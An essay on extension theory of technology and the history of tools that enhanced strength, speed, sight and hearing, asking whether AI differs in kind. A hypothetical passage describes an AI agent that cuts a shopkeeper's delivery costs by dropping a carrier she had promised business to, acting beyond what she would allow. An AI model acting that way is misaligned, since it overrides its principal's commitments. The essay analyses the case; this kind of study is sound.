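# Technology as enhancement of human strength, speed, sight and hearing, and whether enhanced intelligence differs in kind

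## What it means for a tool to extend a human power

People have long explained tools by comparing them to parts of the body. A hammer adds weight to the fist, a telescope lets the eye see farther, and a car does the work of the legs. Philosophers of technology call this extension theory. Clive Lawson's chapter *Technology and the Extension of Human Capabilities* (2017) applies the name to any theory on which artifacts replicate, amplify or supplement the faculties of body or mind, and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle. For most of history these tools gave people more strength, speed, sight or hearing, and people mostly welcomed them. Computers, and now artificial intelligence (AI), raise the question of whether a tool that adds to thinking, or does the thinking itself, is the same kind of tool.

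In July 1945 the editor of *The Atlantic Monthly* wrote that inventions had for years extended "man's physical powers rather than the powers of his mind". The editor's examples were trip hammers, which multiply the fists, and microscopes, which sharpen the eye. The remark introduced *As We May Think* (1945), an article by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. Bush's own account complicates this contrast, because it includes older aids to thought. He credits science with having already given people a record of ideas that they can consult and draw on, so that knowledge outlives the individual who had it. He also mentions a calculating machine that Leibniz invented two centuries earlier, which never came into use because building one took more labour than it saved. By 1945, however, factories could make complicated devices that were cheap and reliable.

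Bush draws a line between mature and repetitive thought. He writes that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," but that there can be powerful mechanical aids for repetitive thought. In his view, repetitive thought includes adding a column of figures and any other reasoning that follows established logical rules, once somebody has done the creative part of choosing the data and the procedure. This line is better than the editor's because it separates two things a person does when solving a problem, and we can ask which of them any given machine has taken over.

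### Copies of organs, amplified functions, extended intentions

The first book-length theory of extension came from Ernst Kapp, a German schoolteacher and geographer. In *Grundlinien einer Philosophie der Technik* ("Elements of a Philosophy of Technology", 1877, reissued in 2015), he argued that tools copy organs. People unconsciously transfer the form and proportions of their own bodies to the things they make, and notice the likeness only later. A bent finger becomes a hook, and the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl. His model case was the American axe, which outperformed the German one, he thought, because its proportions faithfully reproduced those of a living original. He also argued that telegraph cables copied the nerves and railways copied the blood vessels. By the last chapter he had concluded that artifacts were "without exception" copies of organic parts, and he treated the state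 as a projection of the entire body.

On Kapp's theory, a machine that resembles an organism is a likeness that people have made, and the resemblance does not show that organisms are machines. In *En el principio era la mano* (2019), Maurizio Esposito compares this to a painting of Louis XVI, which resembles the king without leading anyone to conclude that it is the king. Kapp would presumably have said the same of a machine that resembles a mind.

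Kapp's theory fails because it claims to hold "without exception." In *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties* (2000), which compares several extension theories, the philosopher Philip Brey offers fishing nets, telephones and airplanes as counterexamples. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so the likeness of a net to webbed fingers, or of a wing to an outstretched arm, is weak evidence that one was modeled on the other. It is hard to believe that the makers of nets and wings were copying their own limbs, even unconsciously.

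Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, explained extension by function rather than shape. In *Understanding Media* (1964), a tool extends an organ by doing the organ's job with more power or speed. Clothing extends the skin, the wheel extends the feet, and radio extends the ear over long distances. Electric media take over the nervous system's work of storing and handling information. McLuhan expected the series to end with "the technological simulation of consciousness". A conscious computer, he wrote, would still be an extension of human consciousness, as a telescope is of the eyes or a ventriloquist's dummy is of the ventriloquist.

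That is about as plain a statement as exists of the view that machine intelligence continues the old story, and the two comparisons carry all of its weight. They carry it badly. A telescope shows nothing until somebody puts an eye to it, and every word the dummy "speaks" comes from the ventriloquist. A computer that was conscious in its own right would lack exactly this dependence on a person, so McLuhan owes a further reason for calling its consciousness an extension of ours. (He was no simple enthusiast, either. He thought that each extension numbs the faculty it extends, and he worried that people were turning into "servomechanisms" of their own devices.)

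Brey's more basic objection is that some tools, even ones far simpler than a conscious computer, do things that no part of the body does. No human organ gives light as an electric lamp does, and explosives, electromagnets and roads have no bodily counterpart either. A defender of McLuhan can describe functions very abstractly and say, for instance, that an ionizer and a hand both "transform matter", but a comparison that abstract is uninformative, even though it can't be refuted.

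In *Hand's End* (1993), David Rothenberg drops the theory's focus on organs and argues that tools chiefly extend human intention. People want something done and use a tool to do it. He sorts tools into extensions of action, such as hand tools, vehicles and waterwheels, and extensions of thought, which include telescopes and microscopes as well as calculators, languages and photographs. McLuhan also classed the senses with the mind, but the *Atlantic*'s editor had listed the microscope among inventions that extend physical powers. So sight and hearing, two of the four powers that older tools are supposed to have enhanced, count as physical or mental depending on the writer. This is a reason to be wary of any argument that assumes tools used to be physical and have only now become mental.

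Rothenberg also argued that technology can extend only faculties whose mechanical workings people understand. In his view, it therefore cannot extend judgment, morality or what he called the sense of place. If he is right, the worry about enhanced intelligence is partly misplaced, because the faculties that matter most would stay with people whatever engineers did.

His limit assumes that engineers work out the mechanism of a skill before they build a machine to perform it. That is true of a crane or an adding machine, but it fits much of current AI poorly. Engineers now train neural networks on examples of skills that nobody has managed to write down as rules, and the resulting system can perform a task whose mechanism its makers cannot describe. Whether any such performance counts as judgment is a separate question, but people have already proposed machines for the purpose. Alexandre Erler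 and Vincent Müller, in *AI as IA* (2025), discuss designs for a moral adviser that would work out what a user's own stated values imply in a given situation. Rothenberg could answer that the values still come from the user. That seems right as far as it goes, but it would leave his limit covering only part of judgment.

### Brey's repair

Brey thinks Rothenberg was close, but objects that he wavers between a theory about faculties and one about intentions, and that it makes little sense to speak of extending an intention itself. People start life with bodily and mental faculties as their means of carrying out intentions, such as legs for getting about, jaws for eating an apple and memory for finding the way home. Brey's Extension Thesis is that every artifact adds to these means.

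His illustration is an apple hanging ten feet up in a tree that nobody can climb. A person standing underneath intends to get the apple but has no faculty that will do it. A ladder, a long stick or a chainsaw would bring the apple within reach, and none of them has to resemble an organ or do an organ's job. The electric lamp likewise stops being a counterexample, because people intend to see at night and the lamp is a means of doing so.

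The thesis avoids the counterexamples because its conditions are very easy to meet. It covers wedding rings and religious statues, which are means to social and spiritual ends. Brey also counts people and animals as external means when they are put to work for somebody else's purposes, a comparison that becomes important once machines begin to act without step-by-step direction. Steffen Steinert points out in *Taking Stock of Extension Theory of Technology* (2016) that a tool is sometimes the only means available. Nobody can propel subatomic particles by hand, for example, so physicists need an accelerator. Because the thesis fits all these cases, we can use it to classify an AI system as an extension if it serves somebody's intention, but it hardly helps us decide whether the system is a new sort of extension.

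The thesis also leaves open who gains. Maximilian Pieper, in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human* (2024), objects that extension theories look at one user and one artifact and leave out the labour, materials and energy needed to provide the artifact. They therefore don't address whether a gain in one person's capabilities depends on a loss in somebody else's. He is mainly concerned with modern energy technology and AI, and cites critics of AI's heavy electricity use and its reliance on low-paid workers who label data. Pieper's objection is a little hard on Brey, who notes that one artifact can serve several people's intentions at once (a seat belt protects the driver from injury and the insurer from a payout). But Pieper is right about the concept, because calling a tool an extension only describes its relation to an intention, and showing that the tool does good requires separate evidence.

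### Sorting tools by their relation to the user

More help comes from the distinctions that Brey draws among extensions. He begins by asking whether people can already do the kind of thing the tool does. If they cannot, the tool is a *complementary* extension, which puts a new ability beside the old ones, as a magnet or a cigarette lighter does. If they can, the tool is an *amplificatory* extension, and it may stand in any of these relations to the faculty concerned:

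- **Replacement.** The tool does the faculty's job and makes the faculty unnecessary for the purpose. A driver does not use the legs as a means of transport.
- **Supplementation.** The tool does the same job alongside the faculty. Clothing keeps the body warm while the skin goes on regulating heat as well.
- **Enhancement.** The tool works together with the faculty, and the pair is more powerful than the faculty alone. A telescope gathers the light, but the eye still does the seeing.

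Of two devices that look alike, one may enhance a human power while the other replaces it. A megaphone enhances the voice because it produces sound only when someone speaks into it, whereas a speech synthesizer replaces the voice because it produces speech without one. Similarly, a telescope enhances sight, whereas an infrared detector replaces it. A tool can also work closely with the body without enhancing it. A saw works only in a moving hand, but Brey denies that it amplifies the hand, because bare hands cannot saw at all. A piano also needs moving hands but does not amplify something they can do without it.

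"Enhancement" has another common meaning. Erler and Müller use it for technology that raises a person's functioning above normal or adds a capacity people normally lack, which excludes treatment that only restores health. Ordinary spectacles enhance sight in Brey's sense because, like a telescope, they bend light before it reaches the eye, but not in Erler and Müller's sense, because they only bring weak sight up to normal. From here on, this report uses the word in Brey's sense.

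How we classify a hammer depends on which task we have in mind, and no fact about the hammer settles that. It enhances striking, which people can do with a fist, by adding mass and hardness to the swing of the arm. But if the task is driving nails, the hammer belongs with the saw, because no fist can drive a nail. An excavator replaces the strength of the arms and back, because its engine supplies all the force that moves the earth, but it does not replace the operator's eyes or the decision about where the trench should go. Since a machine can replace one faculty while the operator makes full use of others, it makes sense to ask what it replaces before asking whether it replaces the person.

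The calculator divides the authors. Erler and Müller report the usual view that it does nothing for a person's mathematical ability and simply does the multiplication in the person's place. That is replacement. Brey describes the user and the calculator as a single unit that does the calculation together, since the machine needs a skilled user who knows which operations to perform and in what order. That sounds more like enhancement. I think both descriptions are accurate, of different tasks. Somebody who wants to know what a new roof will cost has to decide what to measure and what to multiply by what, and the calculator then replaces the arithmetic inside a piece of reasoning that it enhances as a whole. Bush's line between choosing the procedure and carrying it out runs through exactly this spot. (Some philosophers go further and count a notebook or a calculator as part of the user's mind,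 a claim that belongs with the history of aids to thought.)

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without direction at each step. Erler and Müller distinguish two current meanings of "AI". The older is a research programme, dating from the 1950s, to create computer-based agents that can reach goals. The other is the set of methods, such as machine learning and search, that came out of the programme and that people now use for many other purposes.

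Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an agent to reduce her delivery costs. The agent reads the invoices, compares carriers, asks two of them for quotations and moves the account to the cheaper one. It has replaced her in the reading and arithmetic, as a calculator or ledger program would have done in part. But it has also decided which figures to compare and whom to write to, which a calculator leaves to its user, just as a car leaves the route to its driver. Enhancement of her business sense doesn't describe this well either, because a telescope works together with the eye, while the agent may do the whole job while she is asleep. Nor is the agent a complementary extension in any interesting way, since shopkeepers have always compared carriers.

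The Extension Thesis becomes harder to apply at this point. Brey makes human intention the controlling factor in his analysis. The shopkeeper intended to lower her costs. If the agent does this by dropping a carrier to whom she had promised another year's business, it is a means to what she asked for, but it also does something she would have refused to do. This problem doesn't arise with a hammer, which takes no steps of its own between the intention and the result. It is not unique to machines, though, since a human manager could do the same thing as the agent. The example shows only that Brey's classes suit devices that leave the choice of steps to the user, which an agent does not. It does not show that agents are harmful or that they will fail to benefit their users.

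### What "different in kind" could mean

The claim that enhanced intelligence differs in kind from enhanced strength or sight is ambiguous, and people who argue about it often seem to mean different things by it.

One possibility is a very large difference of degree. In Bush's time, relay machines already ran through involved sequences thousands of times as fast as a human operator, and he expected arithmetical machines to become a hundred times faster again. Erler and Müller observe that writers typically explain superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, as more of what people already have. A gap of that size might be the most important fact about a technology, but we cannot judge from size alone whether to expect the old benefits. An excavator is enormously stronger than a man with a spade, but its strength alone gives no reason to treat it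 as a break with the spade. Size can matter indirectly. If a machine produces in a minute an argument that an expert would need a year to follow, perhaps nobody will check it, and the lack of checking would then be the problem.

Enhanced intelligence might also differ in the relation between the tool and its user. An agent that chooses the steps itself is further removed from its user than a telescope is. This is a real difference, which the categories above bring out, but earlier tools have often differed in the same way. Spectacles enhanced seeing while the car replaced walking, and people on the whole counted both as gains. A new relation between tool and user is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it isn't enough on its own to show that the pattern has broken.

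The remaining possibility is that the new tool removes a condition on which the benefit of the older ones depended. The argument from the past is roughly that tools that extended human powers have usually been good for people, AI extends a human power, and therefore AI will probably be good for people. This inference is only as strong as AI's similarity to the earlier tools in whatever respect made them beneficial. Their benefit may have depended on four conditions: the person sets the aim, the person can check the result, the tool covers only some human capacities, and the tool does not design its successor. Establishing whether it did requires an argument from the history of the tools.

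This last meaning is the test from here on. It is a stipulation, and a philosopher who thinks a thing's inner nature determines its kind may find it an odd use of the phrase. It is useful because people care whether the reasons for welcoming the plough and the telescope also apply to enhanced intelligence. The result doesn't depend on the size of the enhancement. A calculating machine a million times faster than a clerk may pass if its user sets the problem and has some way to check the answer, while a slow program whose results nobody can check would fail. A technology that fails isn't necessarily harmful, because something else may preserve its benefit when one condition is no longer met. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. The shopkeeper who reads the agent's letters before they go out keeps more of the checking than one who looks only at the final bill.

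## How machines multiplied strength and speed

The lever is about the simplest tool that enhances strength. It is a rigid bar that turns on a fixed point, the fulcrum, and it balances when the force on one side times the length of that arm equals the force on the other side times the length of its arm. If a worker pushes down with 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30-kilogram sack, at the end of an arm 2 metres long, then an arm 0.2 metres long on the other side can hold up 3,000 newtons, because 300 × 2 = 3,000 × 0.2. This is the weight of a block of roughly 300 kilograms, which hardly anybody could lift unaided.

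In exchange for the extra force, the worker has to push over a longer distance. To raise the block by 10 centimetres, the worker must push the long end down by a metre. In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force, and here it comes to 300 joules on each side (300 newtons over 1 metre, or 3,000 newtons over a tenth of a metre). The lever increases the force but adds no work, and friction wastes a little of the work the worker puts in.

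Pulleys, ramps and screws work on the same principle. Vaclav Smil's *Energy and Civilization* (2017) describes a set of pulleys with which a worker can raise a 200-kilogram stone by pulling only as hard as it takes to hold up 25 kilograms. But lifting the stone 10 metres means hauling in 80 metres of cord. A scythe is a lever used the other way round. The mower pushes close to the pivot, which takes more force, and the far end of the blade moves faster than the mower's hands.

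People can keep up a modest effort for hours, and devices that add no work let them use that effort to move loads too heavy to shift in one heave. Adding more people helps only up to a point because, as Smil notes, a limited number can fit around a heavy object. Ropes and capstans (upright drums that wind in rope as people walk round them) let a crowd work on one load from a distance. In St Petersburg in August 1832, 1,700 soldiers working 60 capstans raised a 604-tonne granite column in 105 minutes, with their muscles supplying all the energy.

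### Power from outside the body

Human muscles supply little power. In 1798 the French physicist Charles-Augustin de Coulomb studied how much work men did in a day, including porters who carried 68-kilogram loads of wood up 12 metres, 66 times a day. Smil calculates that the porters worked at about 120 watts (joules per second), and that a man climbing Tenerife in just under eight hours worked at about 75. Later measurements confirmed that most men can sustain between 75 and 120 watts. A worker on a treadwheel could reach 150 to 200 watts, but only in short bursts.

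Simple machines could not raise this total, so raising it required another source of energy. An ox turns grass into pulling power, a waterwheel takes energy from a falling stream, and a steam engine takes it from burning coal. As early as the first century BCE, the poet Antipater of Thessalonica told the women who ground grain by hand that they could sleep past cockcrow, since water nymphs now turned the millstones.

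Still, the change was slow. Smil estimates that in the Roman Empire waterwheels supplied less than 1% as much useful mechanical energy as people and draft animals did. By 1086 the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, recorded 5,624 mills in the south and east of the country, one for every 350 people. Steam also added power slowly at first. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) puts sales of James Watt's engines for driving machinery at 308 by 1800. According to a talk from the University of Houston, all the steam engines built by then had a combined capacity about equal to that of one large stationary diesel engine today.

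Smil (2004), in *World History and Energy*, puts the average Watt engine at about 20 kilowatts and the largest steam turbines at 1.5 gigawatts. He also estimates that a well-equipped American household with three vehicles controls nearly half a megawatt. The house itself accounts for about 30 kilowatts, which leaves roughly 150 kilowatts for each vehicle. Dividing these figures by the power one person can sustain gives the following equivalents.

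| Source of power | Power | People at 75 watts each | People at 100 watts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard horse | 746 watts | 10 | 7 |
| Average Watt engine | 20 kilowatts | 270 | 200 |
| Modern car, at full power | 150 kilowatts | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Largest steam turbine | 1.5 gigawatts | 20 million | 15 million |

The comparison slightly understates what people can do, because a car seldom runs at full power, whereas the human figures are for work that somebody can keep up for hours. It also greatly overstates what they could do together, because nobody could put 20 million people to work on one shaft. The Globalist's *The History of Energy Since 10,000 B.C* observes that it was usually impossible to gather more than a few thousand people for a single building project or battle. A turbine therefore does work that no crowd could do, just as the lever did work that one worker's arms could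 not.

In Brey's terms, a lever enhances human strength, while an engine replaces it. By Smil's figures, the maximum sustained power available from a single source grew about 15 million times over 10,000 years, and more than 99% of that increase came in the twentieth century. The people who run a power station still choose when its turbine runs and can read its output on a meter.

### Speed and the bicycle

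A person walks at about 5 kilometres an hour. A horse can gallop at over 40, but it soon tires. Riders for the Pony Express, the American mail service that began in 1860, averaged only about 13 kilometres an hour between Missouri and California, even though they changed horses every 15 to 25 kilometres. According to Smil, horse-drawn coaches averaged under 10 kilometres an hour for centuries. By 1900 trains could easily go ten times as fast as the coaches, and in April 2007 a French test train reached 574.8 kilometres an hour.

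The Wright brothers' first powered flight, in December 1903, covered 37 metres in 12 seconds against a strong headwind. Its ground speed was about 11 kilometres an hour, slower than a leisurely cyclist. Within about 55 years, jet airliners were carrying passengers at around 900 kilometres an hour. In May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at nearly 40,000 kilometres an hour, about 8,000 times walking pace.

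Nearly all of this came from engines, but a few tools made people faster under their own power. Ice skates are one of the oldest. Formenti, Askew and Minetti, in *Tools and strategies to improve human locomotion performance and safety throughout history*, compare animal-bone skates from about 1800 BCE with later models. Skating one metre took 4.62 joules per kilogram of body mass on bone skates and 1.32 on skates from 2004. They calculate that by the fifteenth century a skater could travel more than twice as far as a runner in the same time with the same effort. Their estimate that a skater on modern skates could average about 40 kilometres an hour for four hours seems high, since their three test skaters averaged 24 at the pace meant to last that long.

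The bicycle let people travel faster by road with less effort. Its first forerunner, the Draisienne of 1816 to 1818, had two wheels but no pedals, so the rider pushed along the ground with their feet. A French model of 1863 had pedals fixed to the front wheel. The Rover of 1885, which drove the rear wheel by a chain, had most of the features of a modern bicycle. In *Bicycle Technology*, Wilson (1973) calculates that walking uses about 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre and cycling about 0.15. A 70-kilogram person therefore uses about 52 kilocalories per kilometre walking and about 10 cycling. Wilson adds that the cyclist travels three or four times as fast.

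A bicycle can save four-fifths of the energy a walker uses, even without an engine, because much of that energy does not go into moving forward. Muscles use energy whenever they are tense, so even standing still takes energy. Walkers also raise and lower the whole body at each step, speed up and slow down their legs, and lose energy each time a foot hits the ground. A cyclist sits, so the legs don't have to hold the body up. The feet turn smoothly, each leg going down helps push the other one up, and the wheels roll with little friction.

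Gears let a cyclist go faster without moving the legs faster. This helps because, as Daily Maverick's *Cycling can be 4 times more efficient than walking* (2025) explains, a muscle grows weaker and uses more energy the faster it contracts, which is one reason sprinting is so hard. One turn of the pedals carries a modern bicycle 16 feet (nearly 5 metres) or more, while the foot travels only a little over 1 metre on a typical crank. By the lever law, the push at the road is then less than a quarter of the average push on the pedals, so the bicycle, like the scythe, gives up force for speed.

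Wilson's saving of four-fifths probably holds only at a gentle pace, because air resistance rises with the square of the speed through the air. A 75-kilogram rider needs 100 watts to ride a road bicycle at 20 kilometres an hour, according to notes on the subject at book excerptise. Muscles turn at most 20 to 25% of food energy into motion, so the ride uses at least 17 to 22 kilocalories per kilometre. That is about a third of what the same person would use walking, on Wilson's figures. Wilson also ranked the cyclist first in efficiency among all moving creatures and machines. Scientific American's update of his chart, *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature’s Most Efficient Traveler*, places cyclists only among the most efficient land travellers.

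Even with these corrections, the bicycle is a pure case of enhancement, because all the power comes from the rider and the machine helps waste less of it. In *Energy And Equity*, the social critic Ivan Illich (1978) uses the same figures as Wilson and calls the bicycle "the perfect transducer" for matching the body's energy to the job of moving. A car's engine replaces the driver's legs, so the car would go just as fast if they were twice as strong or half as strong.

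Some machines both enhance the body and partly replace it. *Hip Exoskeleton for Cycling Assistance* describes a motorized frame that helps a cyclist's hips turn and so reduces the energy the rider uses, largely because the motor supplies power. An electric bicycle likewise enhances the legs through its gears and partly replaces them through its battery.

### Steering, timing and the first automatic controls

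Drivers may not need their legs, but they still use their eyes, hands and judgment. The great lifts also required people to watch and judge. When the soldiers raised the column in 1832, foremen set the pace by the tension on the ropes, while 100 sailors watched the ropes and pulley blocks and kept them straight. More muscle would not have replaced either group, since an uneven pull could have brought the column down.

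Higher speeds made some of this work harder. A train braking from 100 kilometres an hour may need half a kilometre or more to stop, and its driver often cannot see that far ahead. Railways therefore gave part of the driver's judgment to signalmen along the line. From the 1850s they installed interlocking levers, which physically prevented a signalman from setting two trains on conflicting routes. In this case greater speed did affect who could check what, though people could still inspect the levers and the rules behind them.

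Even older devices reduced the need for a person to watch the machine. A windmill has to face the wind, and for centuries somebody had to turn it by hand. After 1745, according to Smil, English millers could use a fantail instead, a small second wheel set at right angles to the main sails. When the wind shifted, it spun the fantail, which drove a gear that turned the sails back into the wind. The fantail then stood edge-on to the wind and stopped.

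In 1788 Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, which millers already used on their millstones, to regulate the speed of a steam engine. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. An attendant could have worked the valve by hand, but would have had to watch the engine all day and would have reacted more slowly.

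The governor held the engine's speed only approximately. When a mill started more machines and the engine had to work harder, the valve had to stay further open. This required the balls to hang lower, so the engine settled at a slightly lower speed than before. The governor also replaced only the attendant's reactions to changes in speed. People still had to choose the right speed for the mill and do everything else. The governor would hold the chosen speed even if a worker's sleeve was caught in the machinery.

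Later controls took over steering in much the same way. From the 1860s, steam steering engines on large ships moved the rudder to whatever angle the helmsman had set with the wheel. In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd near Paris with his hands off the controls while gyroscopes kept his aeroplane level. These devices did work that had previously taken attention and skill, so machines were supplying small, fixed pieces of judgment as well as strength before computers arrived. In each case a person had set the aim, and anybody present could see the result.

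### Machines that made better machines

Watt's engine needed a close fit between the piston and the cylinder, because any gap let steam leak past and spoiled the vacuum on which the engine's efficiency relied. A cylinder more than a metre across was very hard to make accurately. The boring machines of the time supported the bar that carried the cutting tool at only one end, so it could sag or follow flaws in the casting. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster who made cannon, ran the bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. In 1776 Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, wrote that Wilkinson had bored them several cylinders "almost without error".

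Wilkinson was also one of the engine's first customers. In the same year he began using a Watt engine to blow air into a blast furnace. Merchants and Mechanics records that the firm had sold 24 engines for such work by 1800. This was an early feedback between a technology and its own production, because a better boring machine had made a better engine possible, the engine helped to make iron, and manufacturers needed iron for more machines, including boring machines.

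A lathe spins a piece of wood or metal against a cutting tool, which most turners once held by hand. Around 1800, the London engineer Henry Maudslay clamped the tool in a sliding holder and used a long screw, geared to the spinning metal, to move it steadily along. The evenness of the screw threads the lathe cut then depended on the machine rather than on the turner's hand. An accurate lathe needs an accurate screw, so one good lathe could make the key part of the next.

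One limit of this feedback is that a lathe copies its own faults. If the long screw is slightly uneven, so is every screw it cuts, and lathes built with those screws will be no better. Somebody has to measure the error and find a way to remove it. Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, popularized a method for doing this with flat surfaces. Two metal plates can fit each other perfectly while one is hollow and the other bulges. But if a worker compares three plates in pairs and scrapes away the high spots until every pair fits, all three must be flat. The method produces plates flatter than any the workshop had before, and the extra accuracy comes from the idea and a great deal of scraping rather than from an earlier machine.

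The need for labour, skill and money also slowed the process. According to a history textbook from Macmillan, Watt needed Boulton's capital and had to find mechanics among Britain's locksmiths, tinsmiths and millwrights who could install, regulate and repair his engines. Human strength also limited the work. George Stephenson's workers made parts for an early steam locomotive on a lathe driven by a great wheel that they turned by hand, and Smil notes that they had to rest every five minutes.

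The pace of improvement fits a feedback loop that needed people at every step. By Smil's figures, the largest single source of sustained power went from about 8 kilowatts in 1700 to 100 kilowatts in 1800, 10 megawatts in 1900 and 1.5 gigawatts by the end of the twentieth century. It therefore doubled on average about every 27 years in the eighteenth century, every 15 in the nineteenth and every 14 in the twentieth. Maximum size is only a rough gauge of how well engineers could build, since a bigger turbine is not always more useful. But the doubling time barely changed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when it should have kept shrinking if better machines had made each improvement come sooner than the last.

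## How instruments extended sight and hearing

Like a bicycle, spectacles supply no power of their own. They only change the direction of the light on its way into the eye.

To see a point sharply, the eye must focus the light from that point onto one spot on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. Light from a near object is still spreading when it arrives, so the eye's lens bulges to bend it more. The lens stiffens with age, and by about fifty most people have trouble focusing on a page at reading distance. Opticians measure bending power in dioptres. Reading at a third of a metre takes 3 dioptres more than looking at the horizon. Someone whose eye can add only 1 dioptre cannot focus on anything nearer than a metre, and needs a convex lens (thicker in the middle) to supply the other 2. In a short-sighted eye, light from distant objects focuses in front of the retina, and a concave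 lens (thinner in the middle) corrects this by spreading the light slightly before it enters the eye.

Craftsmen in Italy were making convex spectacles by about 1286. The date comes from a sermon in Florence in which the friar Giordano of Pisa said that the art was not yet twenty years old and that he had met the man who discovered it, but did not name him. The Ophthalmologist dates the sermon to 1305, while Miller's Book Review's *The Story of Eyeglasses from the Middle Ages to my Face* dates it to 1306. A Florentine epitaph credits Salvino degli Armati with the invention. Historians reject this claim, partly because the epitaph calls him "Inventor", a word that fourteenth-century Italians did not use.

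Concave lenses were on sale by the middle of the fifteenth century, when the dukes of Milan ordered spectacles from Florence in large numbers. They ordered convex lenses by the wearer's age, from thirty to seventy, and concave lenses in two strengths. Ilardi (2007) writes in *Renaissance Vision from Spectacles to Telescopes* that by the end of the sixteenth century, spectacles were as common in western and central Europe as desktop computers were in developed countries in his own day.

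### Telescopes and microscopes

In 1609 a rumour reached Padua that a Dutchman had made a tube through which distant things looked near. Galileo Galilei worked out his own version, which he describes in *Sidereus Nuncius* (the "Starry Messenger", 1610). He fitted a lead tube with a convex lens at the far end and a concave lens at the eye. The convex lens makes the incoming light converge, and the concave lens makes the rays parallel again at a steeper angle, so the object looks larger. The magnification is the focal length of the first lens divided by that of the second, so focal lengths of 1 metre and 5 centimetres give a magnification of 20. Galileo's first tube magnified three times, and he soon made one that magnified more than thirty times.

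A telescope's magnification is easy to increase with a stronger eyepiece, but how much the enlarged image shows depends on the aperture, which is the width of the front lens or mirror.

An aperture collects light in proportion to its area, and therefore to the square of its width. A pupil that is fully open in the dark is about 7 millimetres across. The largest single telescopes of recent decades have mirrors about 10 metres across, or 1,430 times as wide, so they gather about two million times as much light. Even the small lenses of 1610 gathered enough extra light to reveal stars too faint for the naked eye. Galileo estimated that these stars outnumbered the known ones by more than ten to one.

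A wider aperture also separates finer detail. Light is a wave and spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point into a small blurred disc. Two points merge when the angle between them, in radians, is less than about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the aperture's diameter. For green light, with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (billionths of a metre), this limit is about 0.014 arcseconds for a 10-metre mirror and 20 arcseconds for the 7-millimetre pupil. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The formula also agrees with the 3.4 arcseconds that Molesini gives for a historic telescope lens with all but the central 40 millimetres covered.

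Neither the eye nor a large telescope usually reaches its theoretical resolution. A person with normal sight can separate points about 60 arcseconds apart, and only in good light, when the pupil is much narrower than 7 millimetres. In the dark the pupil opens, but the outer parts of the eye's lens focus less accurately and the night-sensitive cells of the retina record less detail. For the telescope, moving air normally blurs the image to between half an arcsecond and one arcsecond. A person can therefore just tell one edge of a 24-millimetre coin from the other at about 80 metres. A large telescope can do so at 5 to 10 kilometres through ordinary air, and in theory at about 360 kilometres. Astronomers recover much of the lost detail with adaptive optics, which measures the blur hundreds of times a second and bends a small mirror to cancel it.

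Brey's account of the telescope as an enhancement fits Galileo's instrument, but it fits a 10-metre telescope less well because astronomers almost never look through one. They put a camera at the focus, where it can add up light for hours, compared with about a tenth of a second for the eye. The camera replaces the retina as the light detector, and people look at the finished picture.

The same rule applies to microscopes at close range. At 25 centimetres, about the nearest comfortable viewing distance, 60 arcseconds corresponds to 0.07 millimetres, roughly the width of a hair. The finest visible detail is the finest angle multiplied by the distance, so a wide lens very close to the object helps. The best light microscopes separate points about 0.2 thousandths of a millimetre apart, which is less than half a wavelength and some 300 times finer than the eye can see. They can show bacteria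 but not most viruses, and magnifying the image further reveals no more detail. Magnifying an image a thousand times in each direction also spreads its light over a million times the area, so the specimen needs a bright lamp.

### Hearing aids and the cochlear implant

Sound intensity covers such a wide range that engineers measure it in multiples, using the decibel scale. Each increase of 10 decibels multiplies the intensity by ten, so an increase of 30 decibels multiplies it by a thousand. Zero decibels is about the faintest sound a young adult can hear. Conversation at 1 metre is about 60 decibels, a million times as intense. Loudness grows more slowly than intensity. Most listeners judge a sound 10 decibels stronger to be about twice as loud, so a gain of 30 decibels sounds about eight times as loud.

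The ear trumpet was a hearing aid that caught sound over a wide mouth and funnelled it into the ear canal, which is about 7 millimetres across. Like a lever, it added no energy. A trumpet with a 10-centimetre mouth collects sound from about 200 times the area of the canal, which could in principle raise the intensity by 23 decibels. Real trumpets achieved less, because much of the sound in speech has waves longer than the trumpet itself, and a small horn gathers these poorly.

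The telephone let people hear distant speech without making their ears more sensitive. In open air, sound spreads out and loses 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so conversation that measures 60 decibels at 1 metre would fall to 0 decibels at 1 kilometre, even with no other noise. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone of 1876 turned the vibrations of the air into a varying electric current. A wire carried the current without letting it spread, and a thin plate at the other end turned it back into sound.

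Around 1900 inventors used telephone parts to build the first electric hearing aids. A modern aid has a microphone, an amplifier and a tiny loudspeaker in the ear, and a battery supplies the extra energy. The ear still does the hearing, so the aid does not replace hearing even though it uses an outside source of power.

A hearing aid should amplify faint sounds more than loud ones, instead of raising every sound by the same amount, because in the most common kind of hearing loss faint sounds disappear while loud ones remain as loud as ever. Suppose a healthy ear hears from 10 decibels up to 100, where sound becomes uncomfortable, and a damaged ear hears only from 50 to 100. The aid has to fit a 90-decibel range into a 50-decibel one. It might raise a whisper at 30 decibels by about 30, speech at 60 by about 20 and a shout at 100 not at all. It also adjusts each band of pitch separately, because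 most people lose high pitches first.

Spectacles usually serve a healthy retina, so a sharp image is all the wearer needs, but a hearing aid often serves a damaged inner ear. Hair cells in the cochlea, the coiled tube of the inner ear, turn vibration into nerve signals. Those near the entrance respond to high notes and those farther in to low ones. When many hair cells are dead, the signals are blurred as well as weak, and the listener may hear a voice without making out the words, especially in a noisy room. If nearly all of them are dead, amplification does almost nothing.

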